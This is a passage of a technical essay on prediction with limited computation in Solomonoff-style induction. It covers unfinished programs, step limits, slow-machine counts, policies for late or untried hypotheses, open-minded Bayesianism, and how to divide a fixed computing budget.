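With a mass of 0.09 for a 1, 0.05 for a 0 and 0.02 unresolved, the probability of a 1 lies between 0.09/0.16 and 0.11/0.16, or about 0.56 and 0.69. In the earlier example, where the true masses were both 0.10, the unresolved mass must have been at least 0.06. An unresolved mass of 0.06 gives an interval from 0.45 to 0.75, which contains the ideal forecast of 0.5.

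The width of the interval is u/(a + b + u), so it depends on how large the unresolved mass is relative to the weight of the finished programs that still fit. The interval widens as data accumulate, because each new bit rules out finished programs that predicted it wrongly but cannot rule out a program that has written nothing. Suppose that the true program has 30 bits and is the only finished program that fits, so a is $2^{-30}$, about a billionth, and b is zero. If programs that have written nothing hold a millionth of the prior weight, the interval runs from about 0.001 to 1, which is almost uninformative even though the reasoner has found the true program.

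Running the programs for longer may not help, because some of them run forever without writing another bit. The reasoner can exclude a program if it proves that the program is stuck, for example by noticing that the machine has returned to exactly the same state as before. Turing's result implies that no method detects every stuck program, so u may never fall to zero. No method can always shrink the interval to a single point, because that would make the ideal forecast computable. Leike and Hutter's theorem about lower bounds rules out even a method that guarantees only that the lower end converges to the ideal forecast. The reasoner's policy for unfinished hypotheses determines where in the interval it should place its forecast.

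### When the guarantee runs out

The regret bound requires the true program p* to stay in the sum at every prediction. Suppose p* needs n² steps to write its first n bits, and the reasoner reruns every program from the beginning before each prediction, with a cap of $10^6$ steps. Since 1,000² is $10^6$, p* writes bit 1,000 just as it reaches the cap. Bit 1,001 would take 1,002,001 steps, so p* drops out of the sum.

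If p* has 20 bits and is cut off after bit 1,000, the reasoner's total log loss up to that point is at most 20 ln 2, about 13.9. From bit 1,001 on, its predictions depend on the remaining programs. If these do no better than a fair coin, each further bit adds ln 2 to the loss. After 20 such bits, the added loss equals the bound that would have held for the whole infinite sequence if p* had kept running. By bit 10,000, the added loss is about 6,238. If no remaining program fits the data, the forecast is zero divided by zero, and the reasoner needs another rule for predicting.

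The reasoner can delay this by storing the state of each program and resuming it at the next bit. The cap then applies only to the new work, which for p* is

$$n^2-(n-1)^2 = 2n-1 \text{ steps.}$$

Bit 500,000 takes 999,999 steps and is the last bit within the cap. With stored states, a program stays in the sum forever if it never needs more steps for a bit than the cap allows, and the regret bound holds against every such program. A program whose steps per bit grow without limit eventually drops out, whatever the cap.

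Saving states takes a lot of memory, because the reasoner doesn't know which program is p* and so has to store a state for every program on its list. By bit 500,000, p* alone has taken $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ steps, and if it writes to a new cell of its tape at each step, its state fills that many cells.

### Slow hypotheses disappear together

A step limit removes slow programs, such as those that simulate a process in detail or search through many cases before writing each bit. If one of these generates the data, its closest variants are probably slow too. The reasoner then loses both the true program and its best approximations, unless some faster program happens to imitate it. If the cut-off removed programs at random instead, the errors would tend to cancel, because the missing programs would predict 0 and 1 in roughly the same proportion as the rest.

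In the example with true masses of 0.10, the missing programs had a weight of 0.01 for a 1 and 0.05 for a 0, so the forecast for a 1 was too high. If the missing programs also favour 0 at later bits, the forecast for a 1 will be too high again. More data cannot correct this error, because Bayes's rule only reweights programs that have produced a prediction. Steiner complains that the reasoner drops slow programs without having learned anything against them, and this error is the practical consequence. A speed prior also favours fast programs, but it reduces the weight of slow ones gradually.

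One argument from forum discussions of limited induction is that stopping p after T steps has the same effect as running a slightly longer program, "do what p does for T steps, then write nothing more". As a hypothesis, this longer program predicts that the data will end suddenly. When p* restarts from the beginning each time and stops at the cap of $10^6$ steps, the version of p* that the reasoner uses predicts that the data will end after bit 1,000.

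Solomonoff's prior also contains hypotheses whose output stops at a fixed limit, but they do little harm there because the versions without a limit have more weight. Stating the limit takes extra bits, perhaps 20 for an arbitrary number near a million and fewer for a round one. A reasoner that caps running time has only the limited versions. Normalisation hides this problem by leaving no probability for the output ending, so the reasoner never expects the point at which its slow hypotheses stop producing output.

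### How many programs are slow?

The effect of cutting runs off depends on how much prior weight the slow programs hold. For very small machines, researchers have run every program and counted the slow ones.

Sometimes a cut-off loses nothing. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu ran all programs of up to 84 bits on a register machine for up to 100 instructions each, then proved that every program still running would never halt. This left no unresolved mass up to that length. However, the longest programs had only 12 symbols, because each symbol took 7 bits.

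Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues ran a large collection of Turing machines on blank tapes in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012). Each machine reads and writes 0s and 1s and has n internal states plus a halting state, so there are $(4n+2)^{2n}$ different machines. When a machine halts, its output is the string on the part of the tape it visited. The team wanted to know how often each string appears, to approximate its weight under a universal prior.

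| | 4 states | 5 states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 11,019,960,576 | 26,559,922,791,424 |
| Cut-off | 107 steps | 500 steps |
| Longest run of any machine that halts | 107 steps | 47,176,870 steps |
| Different strings produced | 1,832 | 99,608 |

Cutting off four-state machines after 107 steps loses no halting machines, because mathematicians had already proved that any four-state machine that halts on a blank tape does so within 107 steps. The team's counts imply that about 27% of these machines halt. To save time, the team ran a reduced list of about 3.7 billion machines, leaving out mirror images and machines whose first step settles the outcome. They used simple tests to identify many of the machines that never halt, such as those that move in one direction forever. But 366,784,524 machines, about a tenth of the reduced list, were still running at step 107. Only the earlier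 proof shows that none of them will halt. Without it, a reasoner would have had to count them all as unresolved.

For five states, the team had no such proof and chose 500 steps, a little under five times the four-state limit. To check this choice, they ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps. Only 50 halted between step 500 and step 5,000, about one in 30 million of those unfinished at step 500. About 1.5 billion were still running at the end, so the unresolved share of the sample stayed at about 12%. If the sample is typical, stopping at 500 steps misses roughly 39,000 machines that would have halted by step 5,000, out of nearly ten trillion in the full five-state list, which the team had reduced in the same way.

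The team also fitted an exponential curve to the running times and extrapolated that a halting machine has a chance of about $6 \times 10^{-173}$ of running for more than 500 steps. But in their own sample, 50 machines in 12.3 billion did so, or about 4 in a billion, which is more than 160 orders of magnitude above the estimate. The curve fits the many machines that halt within a few steps but not the rare slow ones, which are those a cut-off removes.

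Cutting runs off seems to have little effect on how often the common output strings appear. For strings of 3 to 8 bits, the exact four-state frequencies account for 99.23% of the variation in the truncated five-state frequencies. Across all 1,832 strings that both collections produced, the rank correlation is 0.93. This comparison is indirect, since the two collections differ in their machines as well as their cut-offs. It also misses strings that only slow machines produce, because those get a frequency of zero. And a machine that halts with a short string is an easier case than a hypothesis that has to keep predicting.

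### The slowest machine that halts

The Busy Beaver number for n states, a concept introduced by the mathematician Tibor Radó, is the longest run of any n-state machine that halts on a blank tape. When Soler-Toscano and colleagues did their experiment, the conjectured value for five states was 47,176,870 steps. The bbchallenge collaboration, an online group of researchers and amateurs, has since proved it. The record machine runs about 94,000 times as long as the team's cut-off of 500 steps, so at the cut-off its running time is no different from that of a machine that never halts.

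The longest run of any machine that halts is 107 steps with four states and more than 47 million with five. These maximums, called Busy Beaver numbers, grow faster than any computable function, so any computable rule that sets a step limit from the machine's size will eventually set it too low. This is the worst case, since only a single machine runs that long and it may have very little weight. But the loss matters if that machine is the true hypothesis.

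### Is a program that is still running likely to halt?

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay look for a time after which a reasoner can fairly assume that an unfinished program will never halt. They begin with a toy machine that has eight 3-bit programs. Two halt at the first step, four halt between steps 8 and 16, and two run forever. A reasoner that stopped at step 5 and assumed the six unfinished programs would never halt would be wrong about four of them.

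For a universal machine, the paper's first result assumes a computable probability distribution over running times. In its main example, the probability of running time i is at most proportional to $2^{-i}$. The paper proves that if a program has not halted after k steps plus a constant, the probability that it will ever halt is below $2^{-k}$. Under this assumption, a reasoner could dismiss a program with million-to-one confidence after about 20 steps plus the constant. The result follows almost entirely from the assumption, which makes long runs exponentially improbable from the start. The paper acknowledges that the choice of distribution is "paramount".

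Another result needs no such assumption. If a program halts after t steps, a slightly longer program can run it, count its steps and print t, so t has a short description. Calude and Stay conclude that an N-bit program still running at time $2^{2N+2c+1}$, where c is the small number of bits that the counting adds, can halt only at a time that has a short description. Because most large numbers have no short description, such times become rarer and rarer as the run continues. For N = 20 and c = 2, the threshold is $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion steps for a single program.

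We can infer little from this about how much prior weight slow programs hold. There are only $2^N$ programs of N bits, so they have at most $2^N$ distinct halting times. The proportion of the first T steps that are halting times is therefore at most $2^N/T$, which tends to zero as T grows, even if every program is extremely slow. A reasoner needs to know how many programs halt late and how much prior weight they have.

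Calude and Stay also point out that the answer depends on the machine. A universal machine could simulate another so inefficiently that short programs take enormous numbers of steps, or its instructions could be so powerful that long calculations finish in very few. They recommend a machine whose step count neither overstates nor understates the amount of computation. The small-machine experiments are likewise evidence about particular languages, so a reasoner using a different language may face a different amount of slow weight.

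### The weight missing from a bounded prior

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of missing prior weight. To get an exact Bayesian forecast to compare with those of language models, Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a language with five kinds of instruction. Each program had a tape of 128 cells and at most 1,024 steps. A program of L instructions takes (L + 1) log₂ 6 bits, rounded up, so the longest take 37 bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, as in Solomonoff's prior.

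Programs that do not halt within 1,024 steps hold 6.2% of the prior weight up to the length limit. Their share rises steadily with length, from zero for programs of one instruction to 24% for programs of 13. Programs beyond the length limit hold another 1.4%, so in this language the step limit excludes more weight than the length limit does. As a reasoner adds longer programs, a growing proportion of them do not finish. The 6.2% includes programs that loop forever as well as slow ones, so the reasoner loses at most this much by stopping at 1,024 steps.

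With 6.2% of the weight unresolved, the honest interval is only about 6 percentage points wide before any data arrive. But a program in this language produces output only when it halts, so data cannot rule out a program that is still running. Once the finished programs that fit the data hold only 1% of the total weight, the interval widens to 0.062/0.072, or 86 percentage points. The reasoner can narrow it by detecting programs stuck in loops, as Ozelim and Zenil also did.

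Ozelim and Zenil describe two ways of treating the missing weight. When a model predicts the next symbol of an output, they add the missing weight to the prediction that the output ends, much as in the forum argument about step limits. When a model predicts a program's whole output from earlier examples, they discard the missing weight and rescale the rest.

On 120 tasks, they also tested the effect of the length limit by comparing forecasts from programs of up to 6 instructions with forecasts from all programs of up to 13. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the forecasts (0 for identical distributions, 1 bit for distributions with nothing in common) was only 0.002 bits. However, the programs that generated these tasks had at most 6 instructions, so both searches included the true program. The test therefore shows that leaving out longer rivals has little effect on the forecasts, but it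 could not measure the effect of leaving out the true program.

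## What should the reasoner believe about hypotheses left unfinished, untried or only roughly right?

Some programs will not have produced a prediction by the time a forecast is due. The reasoner can treat such a program as refuted, give it a default forecast of one half, or let it abstain, which means ignoring it for that round and leaving its weight unchanged.

### One late answer

Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. One is a fast program that always gives probability 3/4 to the bit that then occurs. The other is a slow program that predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, but misses the deadline in round 3. After the first two rounds, the slow program's weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.64.

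| Policy for the late program | Forecast for the actual bit, round 3 | Slow program's weight after round 3 | Forecast for the actual bit, round 4 | Total log loss after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Default of one half | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Abstains | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Refutation increases the loss after round 3, because only the fast program is left and the reasoner loses ln(4/3), about 0.29, in every further round. The default forecast causes a large loss in round 3, but by round 5 its total loss is lower than refutation's (1.00 against 1.11), and it never exceeds 2 ln 2, about 1.39. Abstention does best here, because the slow program still has its earlier weight when it returns.

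Using a default prediction of one half for all the unresolved mass puts the forecast at the midpoint of the interval that must contain the ideal forecast. Refutation and abstention both base the forecast on the finished programs' vote alone, so they differ only in later rounds.

### A guarantee for programs that are sometimes late

In 1997, Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, gave abstention a general form and a regret bound. They call a predictor that may abstain a specialist. It is awake in the rounds in which it predicts and asleep in the others. Let $E_t$ be the set of specialists awake in round t, and let $q_{t,i}$ be the probability that specialist i gives to the bit that occurs. The combined forecast for that bit is

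$$q_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in E_t} w_i\,q_{t,i}}{\sum_{i \in E_t} w_i}.$$

The update then multiplies each awake specialist's weight by $q_{t,i}/q_t$ and leaves each sleeping specialist's weight unchanged. This redistributes weight among the awake specialists without changing their total.

The bound follows from tracking one specialist. If specialist i starts with weight w(i), its weight at the end is w(i) times the product of $q_{t,i}/q_t$ over the rounds in which it was awake. No weight can exceed 1, so taking logarithms gives

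$$\sum_{t:\, i \in E_t} -\ln q_t \;\le\; \sum_{t:\, i \in E_t} -\ln q_{t,i} \;-\; \ln w(i).$$

The regret against specialist i, counted only over the rounds in which it predicts, is at most −ln w(i), the same bound as for a predictor that is never late. In the example, the combined loss in rounds 1, 2 and 4 is 0.34, and the bound is ln 2, about 0.69.

Freund and colleagues let an adversary choose which specialists are awake, so the bound holds whatever makes a program late, even if it is late in the rounds where it would help most. The bound also holds if the reasoner runs only some of its programs in each round. Their main example is sorting news articles by topic. Each specialist responds to one word out of about 100,000 and sleeps unless that word appears, so the computer has to consult only a few specialists per article.

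Because there may be no specialist that forecasts in every round, Freund and colleagues also compare the combined forecast with a fixed mixture of specialists. If the specialists that forecast in each round hold only a tenth of the mixture's weight, the constant in the bound becomes ten times as large.

Abstention is less useful for a program that falls behind permanently. The program in the earlier example that needs n² steps for n bits misses every deadline after bit 1,000, so the bound covers only the first 1,000 rounds. If all the slow programs are late, the forecast comes from the fast ones alone, including any errors they share. If every program is late, the reasoner still needs a default forecast.

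Late predictions usually arrive eventually, and the reasoner can score them then. In the example, the slow program's bit for round 3 is right, and counting it raises the program's weight before round 4 from 0.64 to 0.70, as ordinary Bayesian updating would have done. Late scoring uses more of the evidence, but the bound above no longer applies, because a program can now lose weight for rounds in which the reasoner never used its forecast. For programs that output a single fixed sequence, late scoring still seems right, since one wrong bit refutes them whenever it arrives.

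### The catch-all hypothesis

Other hypotheses were never tried, because the reasoner ran out of time or because nobody has thought of them. Philosophers of science group these under a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the hypotheses listed so far is true. Abner Shimony made it part of his account of scientific inference in 1970. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, connect it with the statistician Dennis Lindley's rule that only logical truths and falsehoods should get prior probabilities of one or zero. A reasoner breaks this rule if it gives the hypotheses on its list a total probability of one.

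But Bayes's rule also needs a likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. "Something else is true" has no definite likelihood, because that depends on what the something else is.

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is dirty. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of $10^{-10}$ for a clean kitchen and $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for a dirty one. Suppose she had given the catch-all a prior of 1% and divided the rest equally between clean and dirty. Her model doesn't determine how probable five positives are under the catch-all. If they were impossible under it, the dirty kitchen would now be practically certain. If they were certain under it, the dirty kitchen would have a probability of about 1.6%.

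Shimony advised giving the catch-all hypothesis no numerical prior. In 1992 John Earman described the catch-all as a reserve of probability from which later theories get their share, but he was dissatisfied with this idea because each new theory would get less than the one before, until new theories had hardly any chance. He also doubted that the idea could describe a scientific revolution.

A reasoner that uses a length-based prior can know the total prior weight of the programs it has not tried, but not how probable they make the data until it runs them. In Ozelim and Zenil's small programming language, for example, the programs beyond the length limit had a total prior weight of 1.4%. Even with such a small weight, they are not safe to ignore once the data have become improbable on every hypothesis examined.

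### Admitting a new hypothesis

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their solution open-minded Bayesianism. In its "vocal" form, the catch-all has a prior τ and a likelihood x, with no values assigned to either. The posterior probabilities of the listed hypotheses then contain these unknowns, but the unknowns cancel in the ratio of any two, so the inspector can still work out that a dirty kitchen is over three million times as probable as a clean one. In the "silent" form, she leaves out the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being on her list.

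The new element is a rule for adding hypotheses to the list. Five positives out of five are improbable even for a dirty kitchen, so the inspector thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always show positive. She gives it a prior, takes that probability from the catch-all, and scales the other priors so that their ratios stay the same. Then she applies the old test results to all three hypotheses. If contaminated strips and a dirty kitchen have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable, and the probability of a dirty kitchen falls from near certainty to about 0.03%. Ordinary reweighting could not produce this result because it cannot add hypotheses to the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent form for routine updating and the vocal form whenever the list changes.

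They anticipate the complaint that such a reasoner never states what it believes outright, only what it would believe if one of its hypotheses were true. They accept this limitation so that the reasoner can add hypotheses. They answer Earman's worry by arguing that a reserve with no definite size cannot run low.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) raise a more serious objection in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*. If a standard Bayesian's list contains the true hypothesis, their forecasts for the next bit will converge to its true probability with probability one. The open-minded Bayesian keeps this guarantee if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, but can lose it if they never stop.

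In their counterexample, the data are fair coin flips and the list already contains the fair coin. From time to time someone proposes a hypothesis that gives probability one to all the flips so far and then makes a biased forecast for the next flip. The reserve is finite, so the i-th newcomer gets a prior of only $2^{-i}\tau$. But the coin hypothesis loses half of its likelihood with every flip, and after about

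$$1 + i - \log_2 \tau$$

flips since the previous newcomer, the next one takes two thirds of the total weight. With τ equal to one half, the twentieth newcomer needs only 22 flips. Every newcomer distorts a forecast, and the distortions never end. Earman feared that latecomers would get too little probability, but in this example they get too much. Sterkenburg and de Heide concede that a scientist who already had a satisfactory hypothesis would probably stop listening to such proposals, though a reasoner cannot know for certain that it has found the truth.

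Their fix is to give a new hypothesis no credit for data seen before it was proposed. The reasoner acts as if the hypothesis had assigned those data the same probability as the reasoner did, so it starts at its prior probability and only later data can change that. This is equivalent to treating the hypothesis as a specialist that was asleep until it was proposed, because a sleeping specialist's weight is updated as if it had made the combined forecast. The inspector would then start with a probability of one third that the strips are contaminated, and three more positive dishes would raise it to about 98%.

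For a reasoner who examines programs, whether a hypothesis should get credit for old data seems to depend on where the hypothesis came from. A program that was always on the list but has only just been examined had a prior of $2^{-L}$ before any data arrived, so it should get full credit for the data it reproduces. In the counterexample, the priors of the new hypotheses don't depend on how much data they memorise. Under a length-based prior, a program that memorises n coin flips nearly always needs about n bits, which lowers its prior by about the same factor that memorising raises its likelihood. The repair is needed when someone writes a hypothesis after seeing the data and does not count its full length.

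### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) reach a similar rule in *Reverse Bayesianism*, but they start from the actions a person can take and the consequences the person knows of. A state of the world assigns one consequence to every action. With two actions and two consequences there are four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. One of their examples is the arrival of syphilis in Europe, a consequence nobody there had previously considered.

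Karni and Vierø derive the change in belief from axioms about choice, one of which is that a person's ranking of lotteries doesn't change when new actions or consequences appear. Under these axioms, probability moves to the new states from all the old ones in proportion to what each had. If the five new states together get 10%, each old state keeps 90% of its probability. Ordinary updating does the reverse when it removes states and scales up the rest.

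The theory fixes the ratios among the old states but not the total share of the new ones, whereas a length-based prior fixes both. When the reasoner finds another program that fits, it adds $2^{-L}$ to the sum and renormalises, which shrinks every old program's share by the same factor.

The proportional rule looks doubtful when a discovery affects some of the old possibilities more than others. Suppose the reasoner has found a 12-bit program A and a 10-bit program B, which both fit the data but disagree about the next bit. B's prediction is favoured 4 to 1. The reasoner then finds an 8-bit program with the same output as A. The new program has 16 times A's weight, so A's prediction is now favoured 17 to 4. The rule therefore holds for the two old programs, whose ratio is still 4 to 1 in B's favour, but not for their predictions.

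Later work relaxes the theory in other ways. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old states as well as add new ones. Karni and Vierø (2016) consider people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, which brings back something like the catch-all.

### Probabilities that change through calculation alone

A program's output is a mathematical fact, and standard probability theory gives every logical or mathematical truth a probability of one. Strictly, a reasoner that is unsure about an unfinished run is therefore incoherent. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that, absurdly, a person who bets on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking replied in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that the theory should require consistency only with what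 the person knows, so that working something out counts as learning. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that thinking can change without any new observation. His standard example was chess, where further analysis changes a player's estimate of a position although the pieces have not moved.

Steiner gives an example from arithmetic in a comment on his 2015 post. The last digit of the googolth prime is fixed, but anyone who cannot calculate it should give 1, 3, 7 and 9 a probability of one quarter each.

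This suggests a fourth policy for unfinished programs. If about one in fifty similar programs has gone on to reproduce the data, the reasoner can give an unfinished 10-bit program a fiftieth of its full weight of $2^{-10}$. When the run ends, the program gets either its full weight or zero. Treating it as refuted is equivalent to setting its chance of success to zero from the start. The estimate is only as reliable as the comparison group, and the success rate of fast programs may be a poor guide to that of slow ones.

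Such estimates also bear on how old evidence can support a new theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey explained in 1983 that the support comes from a logical discovery, when the scientist learns that the theory implies the known facts. A reasoner who finishes a run and finds that the program reproduces the data makes the same kind of discovery.

Steiner considered rescuing Solomonoff induction by assigning probabilities to mathematical facts. He objected that the methods he knew relied on proofs, so instead of running many programs, one would have to search for proofs about many programs. Logical induction, a later method, assigns such probabilities without waiting for a proof.

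### Fifty years of stock prices

All these policies require a program that can reproduce the data within the available computing time. Steiner illustrates what happens without one by imagining the naive scheme running on the largest available supercomputer, with fifty years of stock prices as the data. The scheme tries an enormous number of programs but runs out of time without finding one that reproduces the whole record, so it makes no prediction.

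A rough calculation supports him. Fifty years have about 12,500 trading days, so recording only whether the market rose or fell each day gives about 12,500 bits. If these bits are nearly as irregular as coin flips, any program that reproduces them is nearly 12,500 bits long. A budget of $2^{40}$ steps is too small to run every program of up to 40 bits for even one step.

People who forecast prices use models that they know to be inaccurate. Solomonoff's prior can accommodate such models, as Steiner points out, because a program that is sometimes wrong becomes an exact one when it carries a list of corrections. The question is how many bits the corrections take. For N bits and a model that is wrong on a fraction P of them, an ideal code needs about

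$$N\left[-P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)\right]$$

bits. With 10,000 bits and errors on 5% of them, this is about 2,864. Steiner's scheme divides the data into blocks of b bits and lists the errors in each, at a cost that he puts at no more than

$$\frac{N}{b}\log_2(Pb) + NP\log_2 b.$$

With blocks of 100, stating how many errors each block contains takes about 232 bits and stating where they are takes 3,322, about 3,550 in total. Most of the excess over the ideal comes from listing the errors in a particular order, since the order carries no information. Five errors can be listed in 120 orders, so this wastes nearly 7 bits per block.

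A 200-bit model with Steiner's corrections therefore takes about 3,750 bits, while a program that lists the data takes 10,000, so the corrected model's weight is about $2^{6250}$ times as large.

Steiner's formula gives slightly too few bits. For blocks of 20 it gives 2,161 bits, which is less than any code can achieve for 500 errors in arbitrary places. It allows no bits for stating the number of errors in each block when the average is one per block. Allowing $\log_2(b+1)$ bits per block is safe and raises the total for blocks of 100 to about 3,990 bits, with which the model still wins easily.

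The reasoner can calculate the penalty by running the short model and counting its errors, without searching for the corrections. The ideal penalty equals the log loss, in bits, of a hypothesis that gives the model's prediction a probability of 95% each time. Penalizing errors is therefore equivalent to turning a program that outputs bits into one that outputs probabilities, which one wrong bit cannot refute. In *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, Steiner similarly proposed combining a model of the part that matters with a noise distribution for the rest.

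The penalty for length prevents the reasoner from mistaking luck for skill. With $2^{40}$ steps it can run every program of up to 25 bits for about 16,000 steps, long enough to write 10,000 bits. If the $2^{25}$ programs of exactly 25 bits all guessed at random, the luckiest would be right on about 52.7% of the bits. But a 25-bit model must be right on more than about 52.9% before the model and its corrections together are shorter than a list of the data.

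A 200-bit model needs to be right only about 58% of the time, but the reasoner could never find it by trying every program of that length. Steiner leaves open how a reasoner should choose which models to try, and calls for work on understanding methods other than brute force.

### Messages in two parts and coarser data

Steiner added a note to his post that much of it was already known, partly as minimum message length, a method Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced in 1968. The method judges a model by the length of a two-part message. The first part states the model, and the second states the data in a code based on that model. The best model gives the shortest total message. In the example, the first part takes 200 bits and the second at least 2,864.

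The method also determines how precisely to state a number such as the 5% error rate. Extra digits lengthen the first part of the message and eventually stop shortening the second. For 10,000 observations, the best precision is roughly 7 bits. Minimum message length selects a single model, whereas Solomonoff's forecast averages over all of them. This saves time when forecasting, but ignores the predictions of rivals whose messages are only slightly longer.

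Another option is coarse-graining, which means predicting only some properties of the data with a simpler program that the reasoner has time to run. In Steiner's example, one cellular automaton (a grid whose cells change by fixed rules) predicts whether neighbouring regions of a more complicated automaton will have the same density of black cells. The simpler rules sometimes hold exactly, and Steiner argues that they can predict better than chance even if they hold only for most states.

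A coarse model's accuracy depends on more than how much information it leaves out. Steiner first hoped to estimate accuracy from the amount of information discarded, but gave up the idea because a small difference in starting conditions can send a hurricane along an entirely different route. A forecast that ignores such a difference may therefore get the route badly wrong.

A coarse model can also look accurate by leaving out everything difficult. One remedy is to add a full bit to a model's total description length for every bit it does not try to predict. On 10,000 bits, a 200-bit model that predicts every second bit perfectly then has a total of 5,200 bits, which is longer than the total for the model that predicts every bit with 5% errors.

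Steiner also worried about what using a rough model implies. A reasoner that knows the laws of physics may have to predict a complicated machine by rule of thumb, but it shouldn't conclude that the machine breaks those laws. Abstention handles this well. The exact physical hypothesis makes predictions for simple cases that the reasoner has time to calculate, and abstains on the machine, where the reasoner uses the rule of thumb instead. The exact hypothesis keeps all the weight it gained on the simple cases.

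### When every hypothesis examined is false

A reasoner with limited time should expect none of the hypotheses on its list to be true. Bayesian updating then favours the hypothesis with the lowest log loss, because the ratio of two hypotheses' posterior weights is the ratio of their priors multiplied by e to the power of the difference in their total loss. If the data come from a stable random source and one hypothesis has a lower average loss than all the others, the weight eventually concentrates on that hypothesis.

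The regret bound that Sterkenburg proves holds even if no hypothesis on the list is true. But it compares the reasoner only with single hypotheses on the list, and sometimes a blend of them would do much better. Suppose that each bit is a 1 with probability 0.7, and that the list contains only two hypotheses, which put this probability at 0.6 and 0.8. A reasoner that kept them at equal weight would forecast 0.7. But updating favors the 0.6 hypothesis, whose average loss is 0.6325 per bit, compared with 0.6390 for the other, so in the long run the forecast settles at 0.6. After 100,000 bits, the updating reasoner's total loss is about 2,160 higher than it would have been with the equal blend, although its regret against the better hypothesis is at most ln 2.

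In the shorter run, the weights are misleadingly extreme. After 1,000 bits, chance typically changes the ratio between the weights of the two false hypotheses by a factor of about a million. One hypothesis will usually have nearly all the weight, and about one time in three it is the worse of the two.

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that false assumptions can also make Bayesian updating prefer needlessly complex hypotheses. They fitted curves to data under the assumption that the noise was equally strong everywhere, when about half of the points had no noise. The simplest curve gave the best predictions, but Bayesian updating put much of its weight on complicated ones and so predicted worse. The cause is related to the example of 0.6 and 0.8. A blend of several bad curves can have a lower log loss than any single curve, so the bad curves keep their weight even though the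 blend's average prediction is poor.

Their remedy is to learn more slowly by raising each likelihood to a power η below one before updating. They choose the η that would have predicted the data best so far. With η = 0.1 in the example of 0.6 and 0.8, typical chance variation after 1,000 bits changes the ratio by a factor of only about four, so the forecast usually stays between the two hypotheses and closer to 0.7. The guarantee is weaker, because the regret bound becomes −ln w(i) divided by η. For a 20-bit program, η = 0.1 raises the bound from 13.9 to about 139.

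## Which division of a fixed budget is best?

The best way to divide a fixed budget depends on how much one more step on a hypothesis helps. If a program is useful only once it finishes, running it for one more step usually adds nothing. A simulation becomes a little more accurate with every run, and a comparison between options only has to be accurate enough to pick a good one. In each case below, the reasoner chooses the division in advance and does not change it as results come in.

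### When only a finished run counts

Suppose that a run either delivers its output or yields nothing. Hypothesis i has prior weight $w_i$ and gets $T_i$ steps, and F(t) is the chance that the true program finishes within t steps. The reasoner's chance of finding the true program is

$$\sum_i w_i\,F(T_i), \qquad \text{where } \sum_i T_i = B.$$

The best division follows from a few lines of calculus. This is a derivation from the stated assumptions, not a published theorem about induction. If the last step on one hypothesis added more than the last step on another, the reasoner could gain by moving a step between them. At the best division, the last step on every hypothesis therefore adds the same amount, λ:

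$$w_i\,F'(T_i) = \lambda.$$

Now let $F(t) = 1 - t^{-a}$ for t of at least 1, so that doubling a run divides the chance that it is still unfinished by $2^a$. Then

$$a\,w_i\,T_i^{-(a+1)} = \lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad T_i \propto w_i^{1/(1+a)}.$$

With a = 1, a program's run length is proportional to the square root of its weight. If two programs differ in length by 6 bits, their weights differ 64-fold, so the shorter one gets 8 times as many steps. With a = 9, it gets only about 1.5 times as many, which is close to equal allocation. As a approaches zero, the exponent on the weight approaches 1 and the division approaches Levin allocation.

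Levin allocation is optimal when running times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a program is as likely to need between 10 and 100 steps as between 1,000 and 10,000. F(t) is then proportional to ln t and its slope is proportional to 1/t, so $w_i/T_i$ must be the same for every hypothesis. This assumption about running times suits a reasoner who doesn't know even their rough scale.

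Some hypotheses should get no time at all. With a = 1, the first step never finishes a run, and running for T steps yields $w_i(1/T - 1/T^2)$ per step, which is highest at T = 2, where it equals $w_i/4$. A hypothesis should therefore get at least two steps, or none if $w_i/4$ is below λ. If a program must first reproduce n observations at one bit per step, its chance of finishing is 1 − n/T, so the threshold for getting any time is higher and the minimum rises to 2n steps. With 1,000 observations and $2^{20}$ steps, at most 524 hypotheses should get any time.

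Longer programs may also be slower. If the shortest possible running time is $s_i$ and F is $1 - s_i/t$, the run length is proportional to the square root of $w_i s_i$. When $s_i$ doubles with each extra bit of length, this doubling cancels the halving of the weight, so every program above the cut-off gets the same number of steps.

### Lost ships and hidden programs

Naval analysts worked on another form of this problem. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (De Guenin, 1961) describes the fundamental problem of search theory as allocating a given amount of effort to maximise the probability of finding an object in a given space. The object corresponds to the true program, the places in the space to hypotheses, and the effort to computing steps.

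The mathematician Bernard Koopman founded search theory with a report in 1946, according to INFORMS's *Search Theory* (2017). *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) considered how to divide limited effort between two related tasks. The early solutions assumed that the chance of overlooking the object being sought falls exponentially with effort, and de Guenin extended them to other relationships between effort and the chance of detection.

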